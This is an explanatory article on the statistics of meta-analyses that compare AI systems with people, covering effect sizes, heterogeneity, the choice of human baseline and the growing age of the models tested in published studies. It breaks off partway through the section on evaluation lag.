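# Combining Studies of AI and Human Performance While the Models Keep Changing

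## How studies of AI and human performance are combined

A meta-analysis statistically combines the results of several studies of one question. Medical researchers use it to judge a drug when trials of different sizes disagree, and psychologists and education researchers use it similarly. In recent years, reviewers have also applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Hundreds of studies have given AI systems and people the same tasks, such as diagnosing patients or commenting on students' essays, and reviewers can combine the results to calculate which group did better on average and by how much.

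A single study usually covers one or a few AI models, one task and a limited group of people, so its result may depend a good deal on chance. Averaging over many studies reduces the effect of chance. It also gives teachers, hospital managers and legislators one number, which is much easier to use than thirty papers that disagree.

Statisticians developed the method for things that don't change. A blood pressure drug had the same chemistry in 2020 as in 2010. AI developers replace their models within months, often under the same product name, so two studies of "ChatGPT" may have tested quite different systems. How this affects an average depends on how the average is calculated.

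### A common scale

Studies seldom measure performance in the same units. One team marks essays out of 100, another out of 20, and a third asks judges for a rating from one to five. Before combining the results, the reviewer converts each of them into an effect size, which is the size of a difference on a scale that studies can share. For scores the usual choice is Hedges' g:

g = J × (mean AI score − mean human score) / SD

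Here SD is the pooled standard deviation, a combined measure of how widely scores spread within the two groups. J is a correction slightly below 1, roughly 1 − 3/(4N − 9) for N scores in total, that removes a small upward bias in small samples. Suppose 20 AI answers average 78 points and 20 expert answers average 72, with a standard deviation of 12 in each group. The difference of 6 points is half a standard deviation and J is 0.98, so g is 0.49. If scores follow a bell curve, the average AI answer scores higher than about 69% of the expert answers. Researchers conventionally call a g of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

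Dividing by the standard deviation gives different values of g for the same gap in points if the people in one study are more varied than those in another. Cochrane, an international organisation that produces systematic reviews of health research, warns in its handbook that the method treats differences in standard deviation between studies as differences in measuring scale. For example, an AI system might beat the average person by 6 points in two studies. If one study included only senior specialists, the standard deviation might be 8 and g about 0.75. If the other included a broader mix of people, the standard deviation might be 16 and g about 0.38.

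### Weights

Every g comes with a standard error, which measures how far the estimate would typically stray from the true value by chance. A study with about 90 scored answers on each side has a standard error of roughly 0.15, and it takes four times as many answers to halve that. Precise studies should count for more, so Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, a chapter of the same handbook, describe the standard weight as one divided by the squared standard error:

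pooled effect = Σ(w × g) / Σw, with w = 1/SE²

The pooled effect is a weighted average. The weights used here are those of the fixed-effect model, which assumes that all the studies estimate the same true effect. Brini and Leung (2026), in *Value and Credibility of Meta-Analysis*, compare this to several people measuring the height of one wall and getting different readings only because measuring is imperfect.

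Most collections of studies do not resemble that wall. Tasks, participants and AI systems differ, so the true effect probably differs too. Statisticians call this real variation heterogeneity, and they measure it by τ (tau), the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. The random-effects model allows for it. In that model each study has its own true effect, the true effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation τ, and the analyst estimates the centre of the curve. The weights become

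w = 1/(SE² + τ²)

The added term makes the studies' weights more equal, sometimes drastically so. If a large study has a standard error of 0.05 and a small one has 0.30, the large study counts 36 times as much under the fixed-effect model, but only about 1.6 times as much under the random-effects model with τ at 0.39. A random-effects average therefore gives small studies more influence, which is a problem if they tend to be published only when their results are striking.

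The two models estimate different things even when they produce the same number. Riley, Higgins and Deeks (2011), in *Interpretation of random effects meta-analyses*, made up two sets of ten trials of a blood pressure drug. Both sets gave an average effect of −0.33 with a 95% confidence interval from −0.48 to −0.18, where negative values favour the drug. In one set, the trials' results differed only by chance, so −0.33 was the best estimate of the drug's effect in any setting. In the other, the effects varied widely, so −0.33 was the middle of a range, and the drug might do nothing in some settings. Riley and his co-authors also checked 44 Cochrane reviews that used a random-effects model and found none that correctly interpreted the result as an average of differing effects.

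### Six invented studies

Suppose six studies compare an AI model with experts at the same task, two for each of three successive model generations. Each study estimates an effect size, g, with a standard error of 0.15, and g is positive when the AI does better.

| Model generation | Results of the two studies (g) | Average | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oldest | −0.40 and −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.51 to −0.09 |
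| Middle | 0.05 and 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.11 to 0.31 |
| Newest | 0.50 and 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.39 to 0.81 |

A reviewer who ignored the first column might pool all six results. Because the standard errors are equal, each result would get the same weight, and the pooled effect would be the plain average, 0.13. Under the fixed-effect model, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.01 to 0.25. Since this interval excludes zero, the reviewer could conclude that AI significantly outperforms experts.

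The fixed-effect interval is far too narrow, because the six results clearly do not share one true effect. Their variance is 0.172. Chance accounts for 0.15², or about 0.023, of that. The remaining 0.149 is the estimate of τ², which makes τ about 0.39. The standard error of the random-effects average is the square root of 0.172/6, or 0.17. The interval therefore widens to about −0.20 to 0.46, and the conclusion changes to "no significant difference". Brini and Leung recommend a further adjustment, named after Hartung, Knapp, Sidik and Jonkman, to account for the uncertainty in estimating τ. It would widen the interval again, to about −0.30 to 0.57.

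Reviewers commonly report heterogeneity through another statistic, I², the percentage of the variation in results that comes from real differences rather than chance:

I² = τ² / (τ² + typical SE²)

In the example, I² is 0.149/(0.149 + 0.023), or about 87%. I² is a proportion and does not measure how large the differences between effects are, so Brini and Leung caution against the common reading that such a figure means "the effects differ enormously". If each of the six studies had used ten times as many answers, with the same spread of true effects, I² would rise to about 98% while τ stayed at 0.39. This matters for AI because an automatically scored test can easily have thousands of items, which shrinks the standard errors and pushes I² toward 100% even where the true effects are fairly close together.

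The prediction interval is more informative. It is the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study should fall, and Higgins, Thompson and Spiegelhalter (2009), in *A re-evaluation of random-effects meta-analysis*, proposed a simple formula for it:

prediction interval = M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

M is the random-effects average and SE(M) is its standard error. The multiplier t comes from the t-distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution, and partly allows for τ being estimated from few studies. Six studies give four degrees of freedom (the number of studies minus two), so t is 2.78 and the interval runs from about −1.04 to 1.30. The average AI answer would be worse than about 85% of expert answers at the lower end and better than about 90% of them at the upper end.

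These limits are rough. Deeks and colleagues now subtract one from the number of studies instead of two, which gives about −0.95 to 1.22. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, see no convincing theoretical basis for subtracting two. Their simulations also show that 95% prediction intervals cover 95% of the true effects only on average over many meta-analyses. With few studies, many intervals cover nearly all the true effects and others cover far less than 95%, and a reader cannot tell which kind they have. Brini and Leung generally want ten studies before anyone reports a prediction interval, while Deeks and colleagues accept about five.

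Even a correctly calculated interval would mislead here. The two results within each generation differ by at most 0.20, which is no more than chance would produce in studies of this size, so all the detectable heterogeneity lies between the generations. The random-effects model is meant for differences that nobody could have ranked in advance, a condition called exchangeability. Higgins and colleagues state that this condition fails when analysts believe that a particular feature of the studies matters. Here, anyone who knew which model each team had tested would have guessed the order of the results. The analyst should therefore treat model version as a moderator, a study feature that helps to predict the result. The next study will probably test a fourth generation, and the bell curve around 0.13 cannot be used to predict its result.

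So "no significant difference between AI and experts" is true of the average of these six studies, but not of the oldest generation, which did worse than the experts, or the newest, which did better. The average also does not describe any system that a person could use, and it depends on how many teams tested each model. Adding two more studies of the oldest generation, each with a result of −0.30, would lower the average from 0.13 to below 0.03, although no model would have become worse.

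### "No significant difference" and equality

That phrase could mislead in a second way even if every study had tested the same model. A non-significant result means that the data are compatible with a difference of zero, but they are also compatible with every other value inside the confidence interval. A small or noisy body of evidence will nearly always produce a non-significant average, whatever the true difference is.

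*How does artificial intelligence compare to human feedback?* (Kaliisa, Misiejuk and colleagues, 2025) is a meta-analysis of studies in which some students received feedback on their work from an AI tool and others from a teacher or a fellow student. The abstract reports 41 studies with 4,813 students and a pooled effect of 0.25 in favour of AI, with a confidence interval from −0.11 to 0.60. Kaliisa and colleagues infer that AI feedback is "potentially as effective as human feedback".

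The interval is centred on about 0.25, halfway between zero and 0.50, so the data fit a medium-sized advantage for AI (0.50) about as well as they fit no difference. Its lower end is −0.11, which makes it unlikely that students did much worse *on average* with the AI tools. To claim equality, a reviewer would have to name in advance the largest difference that is too small to matter, and then show that the whole interval lies within that margin. If the margin were 0.2 in either direction, this interval would extend well beyond it.

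The 0.25 figure also rests on much less evidence than the abstract suggests. Reviewers can only pool studies that measured the same kind of outcome, so it comes from the 12 studies, in 11 of the 41 articles, that compared students' performance after the feedback. A separate analysis of how much students improved from a first test to a second gave 0.36, with an interval from −0.37 to 1.1. The finding of "no significant difference" also depends on two outlying studies, published in 2010 and 2013. When Kaliisa and colleagues left them out, the pooled effect fell to 0.19, but its interval narrowed to 0.01 to 0.36, and the advantage for AI became statistically significant.

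The prediction interval for the 12 studies runs from −0.87 to 1.37, with an I² of 75%. An interval this wide leaves room for large differences in either direction, depending on the tool and the classroom. Kaliisa and colleagues observe this themselves, but earlier in the article they conclude the opposite, that such wide intervals make a meaningful difference in future studies unlikely. They also warn readers not to take a lack of significance as evidence of equivalence, yet on the following page they call the same result evidence that AI is "no less effective than human feedback". That claim is nearly defensible for the average, given the lower limit of −0.11, but not for a teacher choosing one tool for one class.

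The team searched the literature on 9 January 2024. Of the 41 articles, 20 were about rule-based programs such as Grammarly and Pigai, which mostly flag errors of grammar and wording, and only five were about generative models such as ChatGPT. Most of the newer studies did not specify which version of the model they used. The pooled effect therefore mostly reflects grammar checkers and automated essay markers. A reader in 2026 is unlikely to think of those tools when reading that "AI feedback is as good as human feedback".

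Non-significant averages are common well beyond AI. *Evaluating evidential strength of statistically nonsignificant meta-analyses with likelihood ratios* (Sharifan, Harrod and colleagues, 2026) examined 936 of them from Cochrane reviews, all with p-values between 0.05 and 0.20. A likelihood ratio compares how well two hypotheses fit the same data. The paper first compared "no difference" with the effect each meta-analysis had observed, and found that 74% of the meta-analyses weakly favoured an effect and 26% were inconclusive. None could favour "no difference", because no hypothesis can fit the data better than the observed value. The paper also compared "no difference" with effects of a size fixed beforehand, in the 732 meta-analyses where agreed sizes existed. "No difference" was supported against a small effect in 20% of these meta-analyses, against a medium effect in 55% and against a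 large one in 75%. Evidence for equality therefore depends on the size of difference it is tested against, which a review leaves out if it reports only "not significant".

Heterogeneity adds a further problem, because the usual test of a random-effects average checks only whether the mean effect is zero. As Higgins and colleagues point out, it cannot distinguish no effect anywhere from real effects that vary around zero. In comparisons of AI and people, an average near zero could therefore mean that the two are interchangeable, that each is clearly better at some things, or that one model wins where another loses. Anyone deciding where to use AI would need to know which.

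### What the average takes for granted

This arithmetic gives an answer for any numbers the reviewer enters, but whether the answer is meaningful depends on three assumptions: that the object of study is stable, that the studies address comparable questions, and that the results are unselected.

A stable object is one that hasn't changed by the time somebody acts on the average. Reviewers of drugs can relax this requirement a little. Deeks and colleagues consider it reasonable to average over different drugs of one class if the question is about the class as a whole. The same reasoning might justify averaging over different AI models. But doctors can usually still prescribe the older drugs in a class, and may have good reason to. A school that buys an AI tool today has little reason to choose the model that researchers tested three years ago, so an average over past models is useful to few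 buyers.

Whether studies are comparable depends on the people and tasks as much as the software. In the feedback studies, the human was a teacher in some cases and a fellow student in others. The pooled effect was 0.41 against teachers and 0.00 against students, although the difference could easily be due to chance. Statisticians disagree somewhat about how much studies can differ and still be pooled. Brini and Leung think reviewers give up on pooling too readily, and would rather they investigate the differences. Deeks and colleagues list not pooling among the proper responses, particularly when studies find effects in opposite directions, as the six invented studies do.

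Results are unselected when a study's chance of reaching the reviewer does not depend on what it found. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a comparison from psychology that shows what can happen when results are selected. Each of 15 topics had both a meta-analysis of the published literature and a replication across many laboratories, which was reported whatever it showed. The meta-analytic averages were nearly three times as large as the replication results.

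## Which people, which tasks and which comparison

Reviews of AI and human performance often merge three questions. Does AI alone do better than people? Do people do better with AI than without it? Do people and AI together do better than either does alone? A hospital considering replacing the people who read its scans needs to know whether AI alone does better than they do. If the law requires a doctor to sign every report, the hospital needs to know whether doctors do better with AI. If it can choose any arrangement, it should ask whether the combination does better than either alone.

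One experiment can give quite different answers to these questions. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative on the digital economy, a researcher described an AI system that was more accurate than most radiologists. Radiologists who saw its assessments moved their own towards them, yet on average they became no more accurate. They improved when the AI was confident, but when it was uncertain they did worse than radiologists who had no AI. On average, radiologists using the AI were therefore probably less accurate than the AI alone.

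### The same experiments against four baselines

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, treated the questions separately. They looked for experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together, and found 106 in 74 papers. Many experiments had several conditions or outcomes, so together they yielded 370 effect sizes. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input.

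Because every experiment had measured all three, the team could compare the combination with different baselines without changing the set of studies:

| Combination compared with | Pooled effect (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| AI alone | 0.30 | −0.03 to 0.62 |
| Whichever did better alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Whichever did worse alone | 1.14 | 0.90 to 1.38 |

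From these data, a vendor could truthfully report that AI gives people a medium to large boost, and a critic could truthfully report that combining people and AI makes results worse. The vendor would be comparing the combination with people alone, and the critic with people or AI alone, whichever does better. Vaccaro and colleagues call a gain in the first comparison "human augmentation" and a gain in the second "human-AI synergy". Their earlier draft called both synergy, one weak and one strong. Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* shows that they changed the names after a referee objected that a person who does better with a stronger AI is in much the same position as a person who does better with Google or Word.

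The baselines give such different results because the AI usually did better alone than people did, in 249 of the 370 comparisons. In those, the combination beat people alone by 0.73 but fell short of the AI alone by 0.53. In the other 121, where people did better alone than the AI, the combination beat people by 0.39 and so beat the AI too.

Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, and an AI with the same accuracy, for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying photographs of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are good at a task can also tell when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it overrule the AI in the wrong places.

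The choice of baseline affects which tasks look suitable for AI assistance. When people working with AI were compared with the better of people alone or AI alone, the pooled effect was −0.27 for decision tasks, in which people choose among options or give a number, and 0.19 for creation tasks, such as writing. The difference was statistically significant, although the creation result rests on only 34 effect sizes and its confidence interval includes zero. When the comparison was with people alone, the effect was larger for decision tasks (0.65) than for creation tasks (0.52), but chance could easily produce that difference.

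The better-of-two baseline is also slightly too strict, because analysts pick the better partner after seeing the scores, and a score can be high partly by luck. Suppose people and AI perform equally well, and each average has a chance error of 0.14 standard deviations, as it would for a group of 50 people. The higher average will then typically exceed the true value by about 0.08, so a combination that performs as well as either partner will appear about 0.08 worse. The bias shrinks as the gap between the partners grows, and it is unlikely to account for an average of −0.23.

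A bigger limitation is the spread of the results. Vaccaro and colleagues report a τ² of 1.19 for the comparison with the better partner, which gives a prediction interval of about −2.4 to 1.9. The next experiment could therefore find a large effect in either direction, or none.

The same team, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), has since repeated the exercise for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, pooling 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. The combination performed better than people alone, with an effect of 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, with an effect of −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18). The 2024 review found the same pattern, but it included only experiments that had tested AI alone. The 2026 review also included experiments that had not, and only 171 of its 1,955 effect sizes have an AI-alone result. The two figures therefore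 describe largely different experiments, and researchers who test AI alone may work on tasks where they expect it to be strong.

The −0.35 is also fairly sensitive to a few studies. It shrinks to −0.20 without 8 outlying experiments out of 54. In the 2024 data, the yearly averages rose from −0.56 for papers published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from 2023, which looked like progress. The later figure is not evidence that the rise continued, but it is hard to compare with the 2024 data because the selection changed.

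One of the journal's referees objected that hospitals and courts keep a person involved mainly to catch rare and terrible errors, which barely affect average performance. For example, an AI might err in 2% of cases, with one error in ten fatal, while a doctor using it errs in 3% of cases but never fatally. The AI would be more accurate, but most patients would choose the doctor. Vaccaro and colleagues accepted the point and suggested measures that weight errors by their severity, but a meta-analysis can only use such measures if the original studies report them.

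### Feedback as a missing ingredient

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, argue that the negative average in the 2024 review partly reflects how researchers run these experiments. They checked all 74 papers for whether participants had any chance to learn. In the typical study, participants came for one session, had no practice, worked through about 30 cases and got no feedback on which answers were right. Only 10 of the 74 studies had conditions with such feedback.

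Berger and colleagues then tested feedback as a moderator. Without feedback, the combination did worse than the better partner, with a g of −0.17 (95% credible interval −0.37 to 0.00, the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval). With feedback, g was 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34). They estimate the difference at 0.34 (−0.01 to 0.69). The data are only about 2.4 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't, which is weak evidence.

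The difference was larger when the AI explained its suggestions. With explanations, g was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) when people received feedback and −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) when they didn't. This could be why explanations seemed to make no difference in the original review. They may help people who can check whether the AI was right but mislead those who can't.

However, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so the apparent effect of feedback may come from something else that those ten studies share. Berger and colleagues added each of the original moderators in turn and the direction of the results held, but ten studies are too few to rule out combinations of causes. In three studies with case-by-case data, participants learned to follow a better-performing AI when they had informative signals. This makes the mechanism plausible, but "crucial" in the title is still too strong. Many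 jobs also offer little feedback. A radiologist may not find out for months whether a shadow was a tumour, or may never find out.

### Why 98 results can amount to ten

The studies with feedback supplied 98 effect sizes, almost ten each. Readers will probably overestimate the evidence from that number, because results from one experiment tend to be right or wrong together. For example, researchers may measure the same people's speed and accuracy, or compare several versions of an AI tool with a single control group. If that control group happens to do badly, every version will look better than it is.

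If k results each have variance v and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then

variance of their average = v × (1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k

With ten results and a correlation of 0.6 between them, the variance of their average is 0.64v. An analyst who assumed the results were independent would calculate 0.10v and report a standard error about two and a half times too small. The analyst would also give an experiment with ten outcomes ten times the weight of an equally good experiment with one.

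Reviewers can avoid this by keeping one result per experiment, but they then lose the information they need to compare outcomes and conditions. Vaccaro and colleagues used a three-level model instead:

g(i, j) = μ + u(j) + v(i, j) + e(i, j)

Here g(i, j) is result i from experiment j, and μ is the overall average. u(j) is how far experiment j as a whole differs from that average, perhaps because its participants were unusually skilled. v(i, j) is the real difference between result i and the others in the same experiment, and e(i, j) is chance error. Averaging more results from one experiment reduces the effect of v and e, but not of u, which all those results share.

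In the 2024 data, differences between experiments made up about 74% of the variation in the comparison with the better partner, differences within experiments 24%, and chance 2%. Going from one result to ten in the same experiment therefore reduces the variance of the average by only about 24%, while taking the ten results from separate experiments would reduce it by 90%.

The three-level model still treats the chance errors as independent, which is wrong when several conditions share a control group. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore added robust variance estimation, which calculates the standard error from how far each experiment's results, taken together, fall from the model's predictions. The analyst doesn't need to know how the errors are correlated, but the method works best with many experiments. They also tried grouping the results by paper instead of by experiment, in case experiments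 from the same laboratory resemble each other, and the average changed only from −0.23 to −0.22.

### Which physicians?

A review that only compares AI alone with people can still mix quite different questions, because the people may be students or leading specialists. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison* (Takita, Kabata and colleagues, 2025) covers 83 studies from June 2018 to June 2024 in which generative AI models diagnosed patients, mostly from written cases. GPT-4 appeared in 54 of the studies and GPT-3.5 in 40, and newer models have long since replaced both. The models' pooled accuracy was 52.1% (confidence interval 47.0% to 57.1%).

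Only 17 of the 83 studies also tested physicians. Physicians overall were 9.9 percentage points more accurate than the AI models, but the difference was not significant (interval −2.3 to 22.0). Non-experts were 0.6 points ahead of the models, though the interval (−14.5 to 15.7) is compatible with a lead of about 15 points for either side. Experts were 15.8 points ahead (4.4 to 27.1).

The result for physicians overall depends on whom the researchers recruited. According to the review's table, eight of the 17 studies tested experts, six tested non-experts and three tested both. With more trainees, the overall gap would probably have been smaller. Takita and colleagues also count trainees and residents as non-experts and everyone beyond that stage as an expert, so a newly qualified specialist and a professor with thirty years' experience fall into one group.

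Takita and colleagues rated 63 of the 83 studies (76%) as having a high risk of bias, mainly because of small test sets, some with only six or seven cases, and undisclosed training data. If a model saw a published case and its answer during training, the test partly measures memory. The 20 studies with a low risk of bias also showed no significant difference between AI and physicians (p = 0.07), and the team concludes that the weak studies had not distorted the findings much. But a non-significant result from a much smaller set of studies is weak evidence for that conclusion. The rating tool, PROBAST, was designed for prediction models, and none of its four domains covers the quality of the doctors in the comparison.

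### Direct and indirect comparisons

A comparison is direct when AI and people work on the same cases, and indirect when the reviewer takes an AI result from one set of studies and a human result from another. Takita and colleagues' review makes an indirect comparison for Med-42, a language model for medicine. Only one of the 83 studies tested Med-42, and that study had no physician group, yet the review reports that Med-42 did significantly worse than expert physicians. The team adjusted statistically for specialty, type of task and several other features, but could not adjust for how hard each set of cases was.

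The difficulty of the cases can matter more than who is reading them. *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* (Moraes de Oliveira, Zotter and colleagues, 2026) pooled 31 studies of AI systems that look for tears of the anterior cruciate ligament of the knee on MRI scans. Across all 31, the AI had a sensitivity of 0.94, meaning it found 94% of the real tears. Only four of the studies included radiologists' results on the same data, and in those four the AI's sensitivity was 0.90 and the radiologists' was 0.85.

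The headline figure for AI and the figure for radiologists are nine points apart, but on the same data the gap was five. The other four points are the difference between the AI results in four studies and the AI results in all 31.

Even the five-point difference in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Moraes de Oliveira and colleagues found no significant difference on a summary curve that combines sensitivity with specificity, the share of intact ligaments that a reader correctly identifies as intact (p = 0.78). Yet the confidence intervals for sensitivity alone, 0.88 to 0.92 for AI and 0.83 to 0.87 for radiologists, do not overlap. These intervals are surprisingly narrow for four studies with an I² above 90%, and they may account for chance within each study but leave out most of the variation between studies. The title's description of performance as "comparable" is a reasonable guess, but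 it rests on only four of the 31 studies.

Pooling AI and human results separately can create a false difference between them or hide a real one. Suppose ten studies test AI, eight on easy scans and two on hard ones. Two of the easy-scan studies and both of the hard-scan studies also test doctors.

| Who reads the scans | Accuracy on easy scans | Accuracy on hard scans | Average across studies |
|---|---|---|---|
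| AI (8 easy sets, 2 hard) | 90% | 60% | 84% |
| Doctors as good as the AI (2 easy, 2 hard) | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Doctors 9 points better (2 easy, 2 hard) | 99% | 69% | 84% |

In the second row, the doctors match the AI on every kind of scan but seem to trail by nine points overall. In the third, they beat it by nine points on every kind of scan but seem to tie overall. More studies with the same mix of scans would only make the wrong answer more precise.

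The remedy is to calculate the difference between AI and human performance within each study, then pool the differences. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) did this for ten studies with 20,423 patients in *Comparison of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists in MRI-Based Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*. They measured AUROC, the chance that a reader rates a random scan with cancer as more suspicious than a random scan without it. The AI's AUROC was 0.018 higher on average, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.38).

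Subtraction removes whatever the two sides share, such as an easy set of scans, and it can make the estimate more precise:

variance of (AI − human) = variance of AI + variance of human − 2 × covariance

The covariance is positive when both readers tend to make errors on the same scans, so the difference varies less than it would if they had read different scans.

The prostate review still has weaknesses. Half of its studies used two or three datasets, and Chen and colleagues entered the results from each dataset separately in an ordinary random-effects model, without a level for the study. In their quality ratings, they also marked down one of the ten studies for lacking a direct comparison with radiologists, although studies needed one to be included.

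### How strong was the human side?

Even a direct comparison depends on the quality of its human baseline, the human performance with which an AI system is compared. Researchers usually describe their models in detail but their human participants in a sentence or two, if at all. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 reports that introduced benchmarks, or standard test sets, for answering questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people tested. Only one report gave a time limit for its participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

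When estimating how accurate people are in general, the number of people matters more than the number of answers. If three doctors each read 500 scans, the study has 1,500 answers but covers only three doctors. Suppose accuracy varies between doctors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The average of three then has a standard error of almost 6 points, and the 95% confidence interval for doctors in general extends about 25 points in each direction. More scans would give a more precise estimate of those three doctors' accuracy, but not of other doctors' accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues avoid this problem by treating the person, rather than the answer, as the unit of analysis.

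Test conditions can matter as much. Kang and colleagues took 960 questions from ten benchmarks and had people answer them under four conditions. Participants got 67% right when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and only then saw the question, and 81% when they read the question first and could look at the image for as long as they liked. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the lower human score and 6 beat the higher one. An 80-millisecond glimpse is not a reasonable human baseline, so this comparison overstates the usual problem. But even among people with unlimited viewing time, showing the question before the image raised scores by 5 points, and most reports do not state which came first.

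People can do much worse on a task without their usual tools. V*, one of the ten benchmarks, consists of questions about small details in large images. Its creators published a human score of 99%, but the participants in *HumanVQA*, who saw each image at a fixed size, reached 61% at best. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since Kang and colleagues used a sample of the questions and fewer answer options. Still, they suspect that some details were too small to see on the screen. They recommend letting people zoom in on such tasks, or labelling the human score as limited by the display.

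Letting people use modern tools is realistic, but "people alone" then means people with some AI, and the baseline will shift as the tools improve. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes a human baseline of 424 online workers who could use the internet and AI tools, provided they did not rely exclusively on AI. The workers spent about three minutes on each question and earned £15 an hour. The researchers checked their attention and dropped those who failed, which is good practice. But attention checks don't ensure effort, and an hourly rate by itself gives people little reason to spend ten minutes on a difficult question.

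Researchers also don't agree on whom the baseline should represent. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, given the same instructions and tools as the AI. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design research experiments, uses a much more demanding baseline. Its 24 human participants had research experience directly related to their tasks and were each paid for 4 to 16 hours of background reading before starting. They had the same computing budget, time limit and coding assistant as the AI systems. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the baseline.

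Using the best of several experts' attempts makes the human baseline even higher. If experts' scores follow a bell curve, the better of two is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the typical expert, and the best of five is 1.16 above. An AI system that matched the typical expert would therefore have a g of about −0.56 against the best of two. Comparing AI with the general public and comparing it with the better of two specialists are both legitimate, but a reviewer who pooled the results as "AI against humans" would be averaging two different comparisons.

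Disclosure would at least let reviewers separate such studies. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of AI models' chemical and biological capabilities, developers should report the number of human participants and their qualifications, recruitment and resources. They should also report any differences between the human and AI tests, or explain why they have no human baseline. A reviewer could code all of these details as moderators. Without them, a reviewer can't tell whether an effect size in the AI's favor reflects a weak human baseline or a strong AI system.

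### Narrow questions or broad ones

This might suggest that reviewers should ask only narrow questions, such as whether a particular type of model reads knee scans better than specialist radiologists with their normal equipment. The answer would be specific enough for a hospital to use. An average over bird photographs, house prices and computer code does not describe performance on any task that somebody has to do.

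The first version of the 2024 review covered only 25 papers from a single year. One referee asked for more years, tasks and AI systems, and the editors supported the request. But a later referee objected that the main result combined cases where people were stronger with cases where AI was stronger, which "masks important information". Vaccaro and colleagues ended up using a broad collection of papers and reporting separate results for the two groups.

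The broad collection revealed that the outcome depends on whether the person or the AI is better alone, which a narrow one would have missed. A review confined to fake hotel reviews would have concluded that people make AI's performance worse, and a review confined to birds that the two perform very well together. But moderators are much weaker evidence than experiments. Studies that differ in task also differ in participants, AI systems and payment, and a reviewer who tests a dozen features will probably find one that seems to matter only by chance.

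The moderator that separates studies by who did better alone has a further flaw, because the human-alone score helps determine both a study's group and its effect size. If the people in a study happen to do unusually well alone, the study is more likely to fall in the "people better" group, and its measured gain from AI also shrinks. Some of the link between relative strength and human augmentation therefore comes from using the same score in both places.

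A second broad review offers a partial check. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro and colleagues again found that people gained more from AI when the AI was the stronger partner, but other results changed. Explanations had made no difference in 2024, but in 2026 they were associated with larger gains over people alone. The team ran many tests without correcting for multiple comparisons and calls the findings exploratory.

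The most useful finding may concern the division of labour. By 2024, only three experiments had assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance, too few to support a conclusion. By 2026 there were enough to compare, and combinations that divided the work did better than those that did not, measured both against people alone and against whichever of the person or the AI performed better alone. An experimenter could now test this directly by randomly assigning teams to divide a task or share all of it, and having people alone and AI alone work on the same cases.

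## How old the tested models are when a study appears

Most of the studies in Takita and colleagues' 2025 review tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Even a study with fair cases and a strong human baseline can describe a system that few people still use. In 2026, several teams used different methods to measure how common this is.

The simplest measure is the evaluation lag, which is the time from the release of the newest model a study tested to the study's publication. A second measure is the number of newer models released since the tested one. A third uses a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, and subtracts the tested model's score from that of the best model available. For example, suppose the newest model in a paper from December 2025 is Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic had released that model ten months earlier and had since released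 Claude 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) reports scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) of 142.0 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 149.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. The hypothetical paper is therefore ten months, two major releases or about eight points behind.

Each measure leaves something out. Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Sonnet have the same calendar age because Anthropic released them on the same day, but Opus is clearly more capable. A count of releases depends on how often a developer releases new models. Iacono (2026) points out in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* that two models that are both 200 days old can therefore be very different numbers of releases behind. An index accounts for the size of each step between releases, but a model built for one specialty can score low on it and still be very good at that specialty. All three measures also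 leave out changes in the search tools, reasoning settings and other software around a model, which Iacono calls system distance.

### A growing lag in medical research

*The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) covers 11,628 records on language models from January 2023 to June 2026 in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. A program searched their titles and abstracts for the names of 53 model families, and about half of the records (5,775) named a model that the team could date. Among these, the average lag from a model's release to the record's publication rose from about four months (1.33 quarters) in early 2023 to about eighteen months (6.08 quarters) in spring 2026.

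Some of this rise was inevitable. OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so nobody in early 2023 could have published a study of a two-year-old version. Once a developer stops updating a model family, the family ages by three months every quarter, even if researchers don't change their habits. Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore compared the actual rise with the rise that would have occurred if researchers had kept testing each family as often as they did in 2023.

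In an invented example, model families A and B both start with a lag of one quarter. A's developer then stops releasing new versions, while B's continues. Two years later, the lag is nine quarters for A and still one quarter for B.

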